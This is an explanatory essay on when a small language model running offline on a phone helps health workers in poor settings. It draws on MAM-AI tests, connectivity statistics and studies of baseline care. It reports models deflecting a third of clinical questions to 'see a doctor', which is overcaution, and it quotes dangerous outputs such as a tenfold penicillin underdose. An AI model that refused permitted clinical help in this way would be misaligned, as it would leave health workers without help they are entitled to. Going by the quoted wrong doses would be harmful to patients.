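# When a weaker locally run AI is better than no AI at all

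## The choice and the terms needed to discuss it

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. The best ones run in data centres and people use them over the internet, but small ones now run on an ordinary smartphone with no connection. The small ones make more mistakes, which people with a good connection have little reason to accept. But when someone has a bad connection and no doctor to ask, a small model may be the only help available, and the question is whether they are better off with it than with nothing. Most of the evidence comes from health care.

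*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) reports that most women in Zanzibar, a semi-autonomous group of islands in Tanzania, give birth in government facilities that are often short of staff and supplies, and that the nurses who provide midwifery care there lack midwifery training to international standards. Suppose one of these nurses is looking after a woman with dangerously high blood pressure. She has given the woman magnesium sulfate, a drug that prevents seizures but is toxic in excess, and the next dose is due. The World Health Organization (WHO) advises withholding it if the woman takes fewer than 16 breaths a minute, has no knee reflex, or has passed less than 30 millilitres of urine an hour over the past four hours. That advice is on page 204 of one manual among dozens. The nurse has an Android phone, an intermittent signal, and mobile data she has to pay for.

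She has three options. She can do without AI and rely on memory, a colleague or the manual. She can ask a *local model*, an AI model that runs entirely on her phone or computer. Or she can try a *cloud model*, which runs on a company's servers and is usually larger and more capable, but which she can reach only some of the time. She can also switch between the two, using the local model only when she can't reach the cloud one, so the local model's value depends a lot on how often that happens.

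Coverage maps are a poor guide to the connection people actually get. In *Offline-First Quantized AI*, Okenla, John and colleagues (2026) cite measurements by Nigeria's telecoms regulator showing that rural users got worse mobile broadband than urban users even where both had network coverage. They also cite an estimate from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms, that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. Okenla and colleagues, who work for HelpMum Africa, built an offline assistant for pregnant women, new mothers, caregivers and health workers.

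MAM-AI, the system Ren describes, is an example of the second option, designed for midwives like this one. It answers clinical questions on an Android device without sending patient information over the network. It is still a research prototype. Ren planned a study with nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, but the funding came late and the study did not go ahead. Zanzibar is Swahili-speaking, but the app works only in English. Ren withdrew an earlier bilingual version because nobody had evaluated its safety in Swahili.

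### What fits on a phone, and why

Developers train a language model by making it repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. After each guess, the training software slightly adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right fragment a little more likely. Further training adapts the model to answer questions, and after that the parameters stay fixed. When the midwife types her question, the phone converts it to numbers and combines them with the parameters to calculate a probability for every possible next fragment. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

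No step in this process checks whether the answer is true. A model can produce a wrong dose as fluently as a right one. People in the field call this kind of error a hallucination.

The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size, and it often appears in the name, with "4B" for four billion. More parameters leave room for more medical detail, but they also take up memory, and memory is what phones lack. The sum is simple:

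memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly work with 16 bits per parameter. At that precision, a 4B model needs 8 gigabytes (GB) of memory, which is more than many phones have in total. *Quantisation* means storing the parameters with fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the software rounds each parameter to the nearest of 16 steps on a scale, which a group of neighbouring parameters shares. At 4 bits per parameter, the 4B model needs about 2 GB. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026), a design for mental health software on phones, similarly gives 1 to 2 GB for each of three models with under four billion parameters. Rounding loses information, and only testing can show how much that matters for a given model.

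Real files tend to be larger than the calculated size, because advertised sizes leave out some parameters and some parts of a model need more bits. MAM-AI uses Gemma 4 E4B, a 4B model that anyone can download from Google. Its 4-bit version takes up 3.66 GB of storage and about 3.3 GB of memory while running. Android and the app need another 1.5 to 2 GB of memory, so Ren sets the minimum at a phone with 6 GB and recommends 8 GB. A smaller version with about two billion parameters would run on a 4 GB phone. The midwife can even install the app without a connection, by copying the files from a USB stick or memory card.

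For contrast, DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model that anyone may download, has 671 billion parameters, according to *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (2026). Even at 4 bits each, they would fill about 335 GB of memory, far more than any phone has.

The word "local" needs care because it covers models with very different hardware needs. In the same paper, the "on-device" models include versions of Qwen3.5 with 9, 27 and 35 billion parameters. The largest would need about 17 GB of memory at 4 bits, which is more than the midwife's phone has but within reach of a good desktop computer. A clinic with such a computer and a steady power supply could run a much better local model than she can, and she could learn little about her own model from a good result for that one.

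A small model can get medical detail from its parameters or through *retrieval*, which means finding relevant passages in a stored library and giving them to the model along with the question. MAM-AI's library contains 87 guideline documents, including WHO manuals, British guidelines, field handbooks for poorly equipped clinics, and Tanzanian and Zanzibari standards. Ren's software cut them into 63,650 passages. A second, much smaller model turned each passage into a list of 768 numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists. The whole collection is about 275 megabytes.

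When the midwife asks about magnesium sulfate, the phone turns her question into the same kind of list and finds the three passages whose lists are closest. It adds them to the text that goes to the main model, which writes an answer citing the document and page, and she can open the page to check. Okenla and colleagues' assistant, by contrast, searches its library only when the model requests a search, and otherwise answers directly.

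Retrieval can fail at several points. The library may not cover the question, the search may return a passage on the right subject but about the wrong stage of pregnancy, or the model may make poor use of a good passage. A cloud system can search more widely when its first search goes badly. An offline one has only what its developers packed. (Ren's tests raise real doubts about how much retrieval helps a model this small.)

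### Who would be using it

*Decision support* is software that advises a health worker on diagnosis, treatment or referral, and it is much older than language models. The traditional kind follows fixed rules. For example, a health worker enters a baby's age and breathing rate, and if the rate is above a set limit, the program displays "fast breathing" and the matching treatment. The same entries always give the same advice, and an expert can read every rule beforehand, but the program can handle only the situations its designers foresaw. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) attribute the limited effect of such tools in poorer countries to rigid logic, heavy data entry and a poor fit with the working day.

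Decision support built on a language model lets workers describe a case in their own words. Agweyu and colleagues studied one example in Kenya, a cloud-based tool inside the electronic patient records of 16 primary care clinics. They caution that the training text comes mostly from rich countries, so a model's advice may not suit the diseases, record-keeping style, drugs or equipment of a clinic in Nairobi. The same caution applies to local models. Brey, Gitau and colleagues (2026), in *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care*, propose combining the two kinds of decision support, with a language model handling the conversation on top of rules taken from guidelines. That seems sensible on a phone too, where the model is weakest and a table of rules takes up almost no space.

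The harm a wrong answer does depends partly on who reads it. A *community health worker* is a person with short training who gives basic care and referrals where they live. A *clinical officer* has a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and, in Kenya and many other countries, does much of the work that family doctors do elsewhere. The nurse-midwife also has professional training, though not the full midwifery training her work requires. A clinical officer may notice that a suggested dose is ten times too high. A community health worker is less able to check the dose, and a patient alone with a phone may have no way to check it.

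These workers handle so much of the workload because there are so few doctors. Agweyu and colleagues give about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, against an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Indicator overview* gives the same average for 2023. The newest worldwide estimates, from *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators, 2026), are similar. They work out to roughly one doctor per 3,400 people in sub-Saharan Africa and one per 270 in high-income countries.

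| Workers per 10,000 people, 2023 | Sub-Saharan Africa | Tanzania | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 2.9 | 4.1 | 36.5 |
| Nurses | 14.5 | 10.6 | 121.8 |
| Midwives | 2.7 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Community health workers | 10.1 | 3.4 | 0.1 |

The figures for single countries are rough. Tanzania could have anywhere from 1.9 to 7.8 doctors per 10,000 people. Its very low figure for midwives fits Ren's account of nurses doing midwives' work. The row for community health workers needs the most careful reading. It comes from the first global count, 7.6 million, but the surveys behind it covered only paid workers, and many community health workers are volunteers. The Democratic Republic of the Congo also raises the African average a great deal, with 54 per 10,000 compared with about 5 in Western Africa.

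WHO's *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026) reports that the WHO African region has 46% of the health workers it needs and is expected to be 5.85 million short in 2030. Yet about 943,000 trained health workers in the region had no job in 2024. Some clinics therefore have no doctor or midwife to ask because nobody has found the money to employ one, not because too few people were trained. A government that buys phones and software for these clinics is also choosing not to spend that money on wages.

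### Four questions that people run together

"Does it work?" can mean at least four things when asked about a medical AI model, and people often pass off a good answer to one as an answer to another.

Testers measure a model's accuracy by giving it questions with known answers or by having doctors grade what it writes. These tests are quick and inexpensive, and they account for a large share of published results on medical AI, including all those so far on MAM-AI. Such a test can show, without involving a midwife or a patient, that the model correctly lists the three signs for withholding magnesium sulfate.

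To find out whether a person makes better decisions with the model, somebody has to compare decisions made with it and without it. The midwife may have known the three signs already, in which case a perfect answer changes nothing. She may describe the case badly, distrust a correct answer, or accept a wrong one because it came with a page number. She may never open the app. Brey and colleagues mention rural nurses who see more than 70 patients a day, and for them a tool that adds a minute to each visit adds over an hour to the day.

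Better decisions do not always make patients healthier. If the midwife rightly refers a woman to hospital but there is no transport, the woman is no better off. Many patients also recover whatever anyone decides, so a real improvement in decisions can produce a difference in health too small to detect without thousands of patients. A trial that finds no such difference does not prove the decisions were no better.

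Health results help in judging whether it is right to offer the model, but even more trial data would not settle the question. A tool might help most of its users but harm a few who would have been fine without it, or give a ministry an excuse to leave a midwife's post empty. Some people hold that nobody should offer poor patients a service that rich patients would refuse, while others reply that withholding it leaves poor patients with less.

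The first three questions closely match levels of evaluation in the Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026). The center, a Washington research institute, developed the playbook with 30 experts for projects in poorer countries. The playbook has separate levels for the AI system, its effect on what users think and do, and results such as health or income, with another level for whether people keep using the product. The experts complain that technical teams test the product and neglect its effects, while the people who measure effects neglect the technology. The playbook has no level for the fourth question.

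It does warn that anyone measuring the effect of an AI tool has to define what people would use without it, which "isn't always 'nothing'". The alternative may be a paper-based process or a human adviser. The midwife in Zanzibar has her manual and perhaps a colleague nearby, and a local model has to improve on those.

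## What people do when they have no AI

The midwife's manual and her colleague are part of her *baseline*, which is what would happen to the same person, with the same problem and at the same time, without the tool. The baseline depends on the time because a clinic that opens at eight can't help at 2 a.m. It also depends on the problem, since someone who would wait out a cough might travel half a day to get care for heavy bleeding.

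A villager who falls ill far from a doctor might wait to see whether it passes, take tablets left over from last time, buy drugs at a shop, see a local practitioner with no training, phone a relative, search the web or travel to a clinic. For a group of people, the baseline is an average over these options:

share who get the right treatment = sum over all options of (share who choose the option × share of those who then get the right treatment)

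In an invented example, 100 villagers have a fever. Thirty wait, and none of them gets the right treatment. Forty go to a shop, where 30% get it, twenty see an untrained practitioner, where 40% do, and ten travel to a clinic, where 70% do. In total, 0 + 12 + 8 + 7 = 27 people get the right treatment. If a phone assistant led 50 of the 100 to the right treatment, the gain would be 23. Treating the baseline as zero would overstate that gain as 50. If the ten who used to travel to the clinic stayed at home and used the phone, five of them would get the right treatment instead of seven.

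Some health workers already make good decisions without AI. Community health workers in Rwanda follow a national set of fixed rules for common conditions. According to *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, the protocol for a study there, 1,500 of them had those rules in a phone app by December 2024. Miller, in *Updated mapping of AI in CHW programs*, reports that the workers' own referral decisions were right 97.9% of the time, and that no language model did better. A model that was right 95% of the time would make those decisions worse if the workers always followed it, even though it would do well on most tests. According to the protocol, though, fixed rules can miss unusual cases and conditions outside their scope.

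Some people who are assumed to have no AI may already use it. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026), which describes a trial in two Nigerian clinics, notes that health workers elsewhere already consult language models informally. If workers in a trial's comparison group do this, the trial compares an official AI tool with an unofficial one, and a small difference is weak evidence of how much the official tool would help people who have neither.

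### How good the usual care is

Researchers use *standardised patients* to find out what health workers actually do, because clinic records show only what workers wrote down and interviews show only what they know. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. People from the local community learn to present the same case, visit many providers without revealing who they are, and report what happened. The results are comparable because every provider sees the same case.

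*Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) draws on 3,086 visits by actors posing as patients in India, China, South Africa and Kenya. In the first tuberculosis study of this kind, in Delhi, Das, Kwan and colleagues (2015) found that providers handled only 52 of 250 visits correctly, or 21%. An actor can describe a cough or chest pain but can't fake a seizure or a difficult labour, so we learn little from these studies about childbirth emergencies like those the midwife faces.

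Many of the providers whom poor patients see have no medical qualification. In rural India, one reason is the distance to a doctor. *Informal rural healthcare providers in North and South India* gives an older count of about 28,700 public health centres with doctors for about 641,000 villages, or one for every 22 villages. Another 148,000 smaller centres had only auxiliary nurse-midwives. *Informal Providers*, a review of untrained practitioners in South Asia, cites a study in rural Madhya Pradesh, in central India, where 67% of providers had no medical qualification. Even in public facilities there, untrained staff gave 63% of the care.

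The same review reports that the skill of untrained providers varies enormously between Indian states. They correctly diagnosed eclampsia, the seizures that magnesium sulfate prevents, 94% of the time in the best state and 12% in the worst. The figures were 93% and 5% for tuberculosis, and 91% and 16% for dysentery. The same phone assistant could therefore improve care a great deal in one state and make it worse in another.

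It is less clear how untrained practitioners compare with the nearest clinic. *What Is the Role of Informal Healthcare Providers in Developing Countries?* found 29 articles that measured the quality of their care, but only five compared it with care in the formal sector. Self-treatment is even harder to study, because researchers cannot send an actor to observe how a family chooses tablets at home.

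Providers sometimes give poor care even when they know what to do. *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* describes a study in rural China that tested providers on written cases and, a month later, began sending them standardised patients with symptoms of diabetes or angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart). The difference between the two results is the "know-do gap". *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India* mentions a big know-do gap in earlier Indian work. A language model mainly supplies knowledge, so a correct answer on a phone may change very little if the provider already knows what to do but is rushed or earns more by selling antibiotics.

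Kruk, Gage and colleagues (2018) estimated in *The Lancet* that health care could have prevented 8.6 million deaths in low- and middle-income countries in 2016. About 5 million of the people who died had received poor care, and 3.6 million had not used care at all. The numbers come from a statistical model, and "poor care" includes missing drugs and surgeons as well as bad decisions, so better advice could have prevented only some of the 5 million deaths. Still, visiting a clinic can be risky too, so a phone tool should not be judged as if the clinic were a safe alternative.

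### Who really lacks a stronger AI

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and anyone with a suitable phone and a connection can use a cloud chatbot for free. For these people, the alternative to a weak local model is a strong free one. So it matters how many people can't use cloud chatbots and what prevents them.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026) estimates that 2 billion people are offline. (It has revised its 2025 figure from 2.2 to 2.1 billion.) Yet 97% of the world's population lives within range of at least a 3G signal, and only about 250 million people don't. Even if all of them are offline, roughly seven out of eight offline people have a usable network where they live.

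GSMA (2026), the mobile operators' trade body, gives a higher total of 3.4 billion people who don't use mobile internet. It counts people as users only if they go online on their own mobile device. ITU also counts people who borrow a phone or use a computer, which probably explains much of the difference. GSMA divides its total into a *coverage gap*, people with no mobile broadband where they live, and a *usage gap*, people who have coverage but don't use it. The usage gap is 3.1 billion people, about ten times the coverage gap.

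People in the usage gap are offline for different reasons, and a local model gets round only some of them.

| Obstacle to using a cloud model | How common or severe it is | What a local model would change |
|---|---|---|
| No mobile broadband signal | About 300 million people (GSMA) | Would work for those with a good enough phone |
| No phone that can go online | Most of the 3.1 billion in the usage gap (GSMA) | Nothing, unless someone supplies the phone |
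| Costly data | A basic monthly plan costs 6.1% of average income in the least developed countries (ITU) | Questions cost no data once the model is on the phone |
| Weak reading or digital skills | Lack of digital skills is the most common barrier after phone prices (GSMA) | Very little |
| Poor support for the user's language | Varies by language | Nothing, unless developers build it for that language |

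Local models don't solve the problem in the second row, because a person who can't afford the cheapest phone for a cloud chatbot can't afford a better one to run a model locally. GSMA reports that by the end of 2025, an entry-level phone that could go online cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of a month's income, and 76% in sub-Saharan Africa. Such a phone can't run even the smaller version of MAM-AI, which needs 4 GB of memory.

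Installing a local model is also a problem. MAM-AI's model file is 3.66 GB, more than the 3.4 GB that the average mobile subscription in low-income countries uses in a month, according to ITU. Users therefore almost have to copy the file from a memory card instead of downloading it. A written question and answer take only a few kilobytes, so someone whose only problem is the price of data might do better with a small data allowance than with a local model.

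People without mobile internet are disproportionately rural and female. Devex's *Why are 3.4 billion people still offline?* reports that in low- and middle-income countries, rural adults are 25% less likely than urban adults to use mobile internet, and women are 14% less likely than men. GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026) reports that 810 million women and 595 million men do not use it. An assistant for pregnant women that relies on their own phones will miss many of those who have the worst care without it. Putting the assistant on a health worker's phone partly solves this.

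A pilot in Rwanda gives an idea of why people within reach of a free chatbot might not use one. GiveDirectly (2026), in *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts*, describes offering a cloud chatbot to 832 poor villagers to whom the charity was also giving about $1,000 each. They sent about 21,000 messages in roughly six months, or 25 per person, on subjects that included marriage, market prices and why a child coughs at night. A reader asked why they hadn't been using the free commercial versions already. GiveDirectly answered that digital skills were low, many had no smartphone until the pilot, and free services handled the local language, Kinyarwanda, badly, especially in voice messages. (The same article describes WhatsApp as a platform most of them already used, which is hard to square with the point about smartphones.)

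The villagers used the chatbot more late at night, when other services had closed. This fits the idea that what people can turn to without AI depends on the hour, but the pilot didn't measure whether the chatbot's answers helped anyone. The answers about local markets and services were also worse the more remote the village was.

### Cloud models on a basic phone

A person can reach a cloud model without a smartphone. Jacaranda Health, a maternal health organisation in Kenya, runs a free text-message service called PROMPTS. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) reports that the service receives 15,000 questions a day, in English, Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi mixture of the two. The software flags about 7% of messages, or roughly 1,000 a day, as possibly urgent and sends them straight to nurses, who can read the woman's earlier questions and call her.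 Eighteen nurses cover the service day and night.

In Nigeria, the health nonprofit PATH and the company Viamo have built a voice version for health workers. A worker calls a toll-free number, describes the patient and hears the model's advice. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes their trial of the service, called CHEWA, with 100 community health extension workers in the states of Kano and Oyo. The trial began recruiting patients in June 2025 and was to continue until the workers had used the hotline for about 3,000 patients. Medical experts read the call transcripts the same day. If the advice was dangerous, an expert phones the worker with the correct information, and the worker tries to reach the patient to correct the treatment.

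The results don't seem to be out. In July 2026, PATH's page on this research, *Large language models for health equity*, still listed the study protocol. The results will describe a cloud model whose work doctors check, so only the part about whether workers find spoken advice usable will carry over easily to a local model. An offline phone can't alert a nurse to a message about bleeding, and nobody can call back that afternoon to correct a wrong dose.

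PATH's *CHEWA* (2025) gives the reasoning behind the trial. An earlier Nigerian study found that these workers got good results when they could phone a doctor. PATH argues for AI because it doesn't depend on a doctor being free to answer. That is reasonable where doctors are scarce, but where a health service could staff a phone line, the line is a serious alternative to the model. It isn't part of the baseline because nobody has set it up yet, but a ministry choosing how to spend its money should still compare the two.

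### Three different comparisons

People in a village with no signal can't reach PROMPTS, CHEWA or any other cloud service. They wait, go to drug shops, see untrained practitioners or make long journeys, and a local model has to improve on that mixture. Where those practitioners miss nearly every case of tuberculosis, even a fairly poor model might be an improvement. This is the best case for a local model, but it is rare, because only about 300 million people live outside coverage and many of them have no suitable phone. The most likely user is a health worker whose employer provides a suitable phone. The model then also has to be compared with her own judgement and any paper guidelines or fixed-rule app she already has.

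Suppose a nurse in a town clinic where mobile data is expensive can reach and afford a cloud model for 80% of her questions. A local model can then help only with the other 20%, where she would otherwise rely on her memory, her colleagues and the manual. If she starts using the local model for everything because it is quicker or free, she loses the cloud model's better answers. A trial that compared the local model with no AI would not measure that loss. The clinic might also find that paying for her data costs less than buying her a phone that can run the local model.

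A patient in a city may have a good phone and a good connection but face a three-month wait for a specialist. She can search the web, ask a pharmacist or use a free cloud chatbot tonight. A local model has little to offer her unless she has a reason not to send her symptoms to a company, such as an illness she wants to keep secret. The comparison should also cover the whole three months. If she would eventually have seen the specialist without the tool, it can help by getting her to an emergency department sooner when she needs it, or do harm by persuading her to give up her place in the queue.

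All of these comparisons soon go out of date. In Africa, the share of people without mobile broadband coverage fell from 41% in 2015 to 9% in 2024, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. Over the same period, the usage gap grew by nearly 20 percentage points, to 64%, because networks spread faster than people bought smartphones. Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* (2026) still put it at 64%. Once there is a mast near the village, a health worker with a basic phone can call a hotline like CHEWA, which weakens the case for a local model there.

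Prices can also push people away from local models. GSMA reports that the price of memory chips more than doubled between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, then rose another 80–90% in the next quarter. That is at least a 3.6-fold increase in under a year, driven by demand from AI data centres. More expensive memory keeps more people from getting online, but it hinders the use of local models more than cloud ones because local models need phones with more memory.

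## What a model that fits on a phone can and cannot do

A local model can be weaker than a cloud model in several ways, some more important than others. It may leave out something a midwife needs to know, recommend something dangerous, tell her to find a doctor when there isn't one, take too long, or work badly in her language. A single accuracy score combines these failures. MAM-AI, the prototype for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, is a useful case because Ren measured most of them separately.

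### MAM-AI on 312 Kenyan cases

MAM-AI took a median of 43 seconds to answer a question on Ren's test tablet, or 19 seconds when it used the tablet's graphics chip. Finding the three closest guideline passages took just under two seconds, and the main model, Gemma 4 E4B, spent the rest of the time reading them and writing the answer. The tablet was fast, with 16 GB of memory, and Ren expects cheaper phones to take about twice as long. The app uses only three passages to save time. With 15 passages and no graphics chip, the tablet took about 55 seconds just to begin its answer.

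The main test used 312 primary care cases written by nurses in Kenya. Each came with a doctor's list of the facts that a good answer should contain, and the first score was the share of those facts that the model's answer conveyed:

key-fact recall = (facts stated + ½ × facts partly stated) ÷ facts on the list

An answer that stated two of ten facts fully and one partly would score 0.25. A second score measured safety, where "potentially harmful" meant a small risk that somebody would often catch, and "dangerous" meant the patient would be harmed if the nurse followed the advice.

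With its original instructions, the model was fairly safe, mainly because it gave so little advice. In 32.7% of cases it told the user to see a doctor, or something similar, instead of helping. Its key-fact recall was only 0.139. Ren then rewrote the prompt, the instructions the app sends with every question, to say that the user is a clinician, request the first treatment steps before any advice to refer the patient, and allow the model to name standard drugs and doses. Responses that sent the user elsewhere instead of helping fell to 3.2%, and recall doubled to 0.279. Potentially harmful answers rose from 12.8% to 15.7%, or about nine more among the 312.

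A recall of 0.279 still means the answers conveyed little more than a quarter of the listed facts. But the test is hard, and Qwen3.5-397B, which has about a hundred times as many parameters, scored only 0.420 with the same prompt and retrieval system.

| Model, with the new prompt | Key-fact recall | Deflected the question | Potentially harmful answers | Answers flagged as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
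| Gemma 4 E4B (used in the app) | 0.279 | 3.2% | 15.7% | 1 of 312 |
| Gemma 3n E4B (also fits on a phone) | 0.351 | 0.6% | 31.4% | 11 of 312 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (far too big for a phone) | 0.420 | 0% | 12.5% | 0 of 312 |

Gemma 3n, an earlier Google model of about the same size, recalled more than Gemma 4 but was potentially harmful twice as often. Across the three prompts Ren tried, it gave 4, 11 and 15 answers flagged as dangerous, against 0, 1 and 0 for Gemma 4. In one of them, it recommended the right drug for an adult with syphilis, benzathine penicillin, but at 250,000 units. The correct dose is 2.4 million units, about ten times as much, so the patient would have stayed infected while the nurse thought the infection had been treated. In another answer, it recommended the antibiotic ceftriaxone for a jaundiced newborn, which can lead to brain damage in such infants. Both answers look competent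 to anyone who doesn't already know the right treatment.

Ren put the safer, less helpful model in the app. A prompt can't remove this trade-off between safety and helpfulness, because asking for more detail only works if the model can supply it correctly. A longer prompt that asked the models to work through the case like a consultation raised Qwen3.5-397B's recall to 0.553 and cut its potentially harmful answers to 4.2%. Gemma 3n gave its 15 dangerous answers in response to the same prompt.

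Nobody with medical training has checked these results. An AI model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the answers. When Ren compared it with doctors on a different set of health conversations, its scores matched 84% of their judgements that an answer had met a requirement but only 68% of their judgements that it hadn't, so it misses many failings. A second AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed the answers flagged as dangerous. It confirmed about 21 of Gemma 3n's 30 and rejected Gemma 4's only one, which was ordinary first aid for a choking child. It didn't look for dangerous answers that the first model had missed.

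The sample is also small for measuring rare errors. Even if a perfect judge found no dangerous answers among the 312, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a nurse who asked ten questions a day would get a dangerous answer about every ten days. The planned study with midwives might have shown how often they catch such errors, but it didn't take place. Okenla and colleagues also list Ren's paper as withdrawn from its preprint server, without giving a reason.

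### What a bigger model would add

In a separate test without retrieval, Ren gave the Kenyan cases to models of different sizes. The share of harmful answers fell from 26% at two billion parameters to 16% at four billion and 6–9% at 26 to 33 billion. Key-fact recall rose from 0.27 at the smallest size to about 0.47 at around 30 billion, then levelled off. The two largest models, with 125 and 397 billion parameters, did slightly worse, but they belonged to an older generation, so a newer model of their size might do better.

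Quantising Gemma 4 E4B from 16 bits per parameter to 4 made almost no difference to its performance. Its recall was 0.320 at 16 bits and 0.328 at 4 bits, and its share of harmful answers was 15.4% and 16.4%, differences small enough to be chance. So the phone version is weak because it has few parameters, and storing them more precisely would use more memory for very little benefit.

Developers would put the 2B model on a cheaper phone, so the clinics with the least money would get harmful answers about one time in four instead of one time in six. Whether either rate is acceptable depends partly on what the clinic would do otherwise. A clinic could instead run a model with around 30 billion parameters on one good desktop computer and let nurses reach it over the clinic's own Wi-Fi. That might be a better purchase than several expensive phones, since it would have cut harmful answers by about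 half in this test.

### Why better retrieval did not give better answers

Surprisingly, retrieval didn't help here, though it seems like the obvious remedy for a model that knows too little. With the new prompt, Gemma 4 E4B scored 0.328 without retrieved passages and 0.279 with them. About 16% of its answers were harmful in both cases.

The library wasn't the main problem, since it contained a relevant passage for 96.5% of the Kenyan cases. Nor did a better search help. When Ren replaced the search model, the share of retrieved passages with useful content rose from 27% to 40%, but key-fact recall went from 0.125 to 0.126. (Ren made this comparison with the original prompt.)

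One reason is that a passage can be on the right subject but lack the fact the nurse needs. The three passages given to the model averaged only 2.1 on a relevance scale from 0 to 6. Three passages may also contain only part of a long procedure. Gemma 4 E4B tends to repeat what the passages contain without filling the gaps from its own training, so its answer is then incomplete. But when Ren gave it the right passages for 2,989 questions, only about 3% of its answers contradicted them or added unsupported claims. That rate was similar to Qwen3.5-397B's, while Gemma 3n's was 6–7%.

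Small differences in wording can change which passages the system retrieves, and a nurse who uses the correct medical term can get a worse answer. Ren asked about the same pregnant woman twice, first with the phrase "severe nausea" and then with "hyperemesis gravidarum", the medical name for severe vomiting in pregnancy. The first question retrieved a section on treatment, and the model named several suitable drugs and the tests to order. The second retrieved a definition and a homework exercise for students, and the model recommended "an antiemetic", the general term for a drug against vomiting.

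An app could ignore its library when a search returns irrelevant passages, if it could detect them. The obvious signal is how closely a passage matches the question. A relevant passage scored higher on this measure than an irrelevant one only 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ren considers about 80% the minimum for a usable cut-off.

Ren kept retrieval anyway, because it lets the nurse check an answer against the page it came from. On these figures, a nurse who reads only the answer would do slightly better without retrieval.

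Other teams have had somewhat better results. Okenla and colleagues compared 74 pairs of answers to the same question, one written with retrieved passages and one without. The passages improved 11 answers, made no real difference to 52 and made four worse. The effect on the other seven was unclear. One of the four worse answers was to a question about which maternity and newborn records to keep. The search found advice on nutrition, and the model answered about diet. An AI model judged these pairs too.

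*Offline Surgical QA with Decomposed Retrieval and Synthesis for Resource-Constrained Settings* reports the most encouraging result. A 3B model that retrieved and combined information in several steps answered 63% of surgical questions correctly, compared with 53% for an 8B model with ordinary retrieval and 42.5% for GPT-4o, an older cloud model. The system ran on a laptop and answered in 8 to 15 seconds. This suggests that Ren's result reflects one way of using a library rather than a limit on what small models can do with one. Ren proposes training the model further on examples of good answers drawn from passages.

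### Other offline assistants

Okenla and colleagues chose the 2B version of Gemma 4 for HelpMum's assistant. They also tried Qwen3.5 0.8B, which was about twice as fast in conversation but often lost track of what the user had said earlier. Gemma scored 3.89 out of 4 for keeping track of these details, and Qwen scored 2.18. This matters in a chat about pregnancy because the right answer to a later question may depend on how many weeks pregnant the user said she was at the start.

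Three clinicians rated Gemma's answers to 150 questions written by the organisation's own doctors, and 147 of the answers were accepted. But the clinicians agreed poorly with one another. Their agreement score on safety was 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement. For completeness, one clinician gave the answers an average of 2.63 out of 4, while the other two each gave 3.97. The high acceptance rate doesn't depend entirely on the two lenient clinicians, since the strict one's average across all five qualities was still about 3.5, above the pass mark of 3.2.

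Clinicians accepted 98% of the answers from a 2B model, while Ren's test found 26% of answers harmful at the same size. Different people and programs scored the answers, but the tasks also differed. In Ren's cases, the model has to say how to treat a patient. Most of HelpMum's questions are requests for an explanation of something routine or for help deciding whether to seek care, and its assistant is not supposed to prescribe. A 2B model may well be good enough to explain a vaccination schedule or tell a woman with heavy bleeding to go to hospital, but still be a poor guide to drugs and doses.

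Okenla and colleagues also cast doubt on Ren's estimate that the 2B model would run on a 4 GB phone. On a simulated 4 GB phone, Android shut the model down while it was loading. On a real 6 GB phone, it answered all nine test questions, in a median of 14.3 seconds, although none of the nine used the library.

*Aletheia* (Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3B model for health workers in Uganda that runs on an ordinary laptop. The user enters a patient's symptoms and gets a ranked list of possible diagnoses. In the published test of ten cases, the model ranked the right diagnosis first in eight and in the top three in all ten. With so few cases, the true rate for first place could be anywhere from 49% to 94%. The test cases also came from the same 50 templates the team used to generate most of the training data, so a good score may show only that the model had learned the templates.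 The model recommended the right medical tests 20% of the time. The team is now trying Aletheia informally on real cases and plans a study with at least 500 patients.

Narrower subjects seem easier for small models. *Pocket RAG* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5% accuracy on questions about physical first aid, using a system that needs at most 2 GB of memory and starts answering in 3.7 seconds. First aid involves a limited number of situations with well-known steps, which suits a small model with a small library of documents.

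Crane AI Labs built EaseHealth, a phone assistant of this kind, on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of a Google model. According to Google's *Offline MedGemma deployment for health workers in rural Uganda*, 268 health workers at 15 facilities agreed to take part in a five-day test. They recorded just over 87 assessments, or about one for every three workers. During one long delivery, the app falsely warned of possible eclampsia. The midwife checked and ruled it out, and the mother delivered safely. The test shows that health workers can use such an app during real work, but Google, which has an interest in promoting its model, gives no accuracy figures. The developers also found that most of the workers' own phones had too little memory to run the app.

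### How far behind the cloud

People often describe a weaker AI model as some number of months behind the best models, meaning how long ago the best models reached its level. That number varies a great deal with the hardware and the test.

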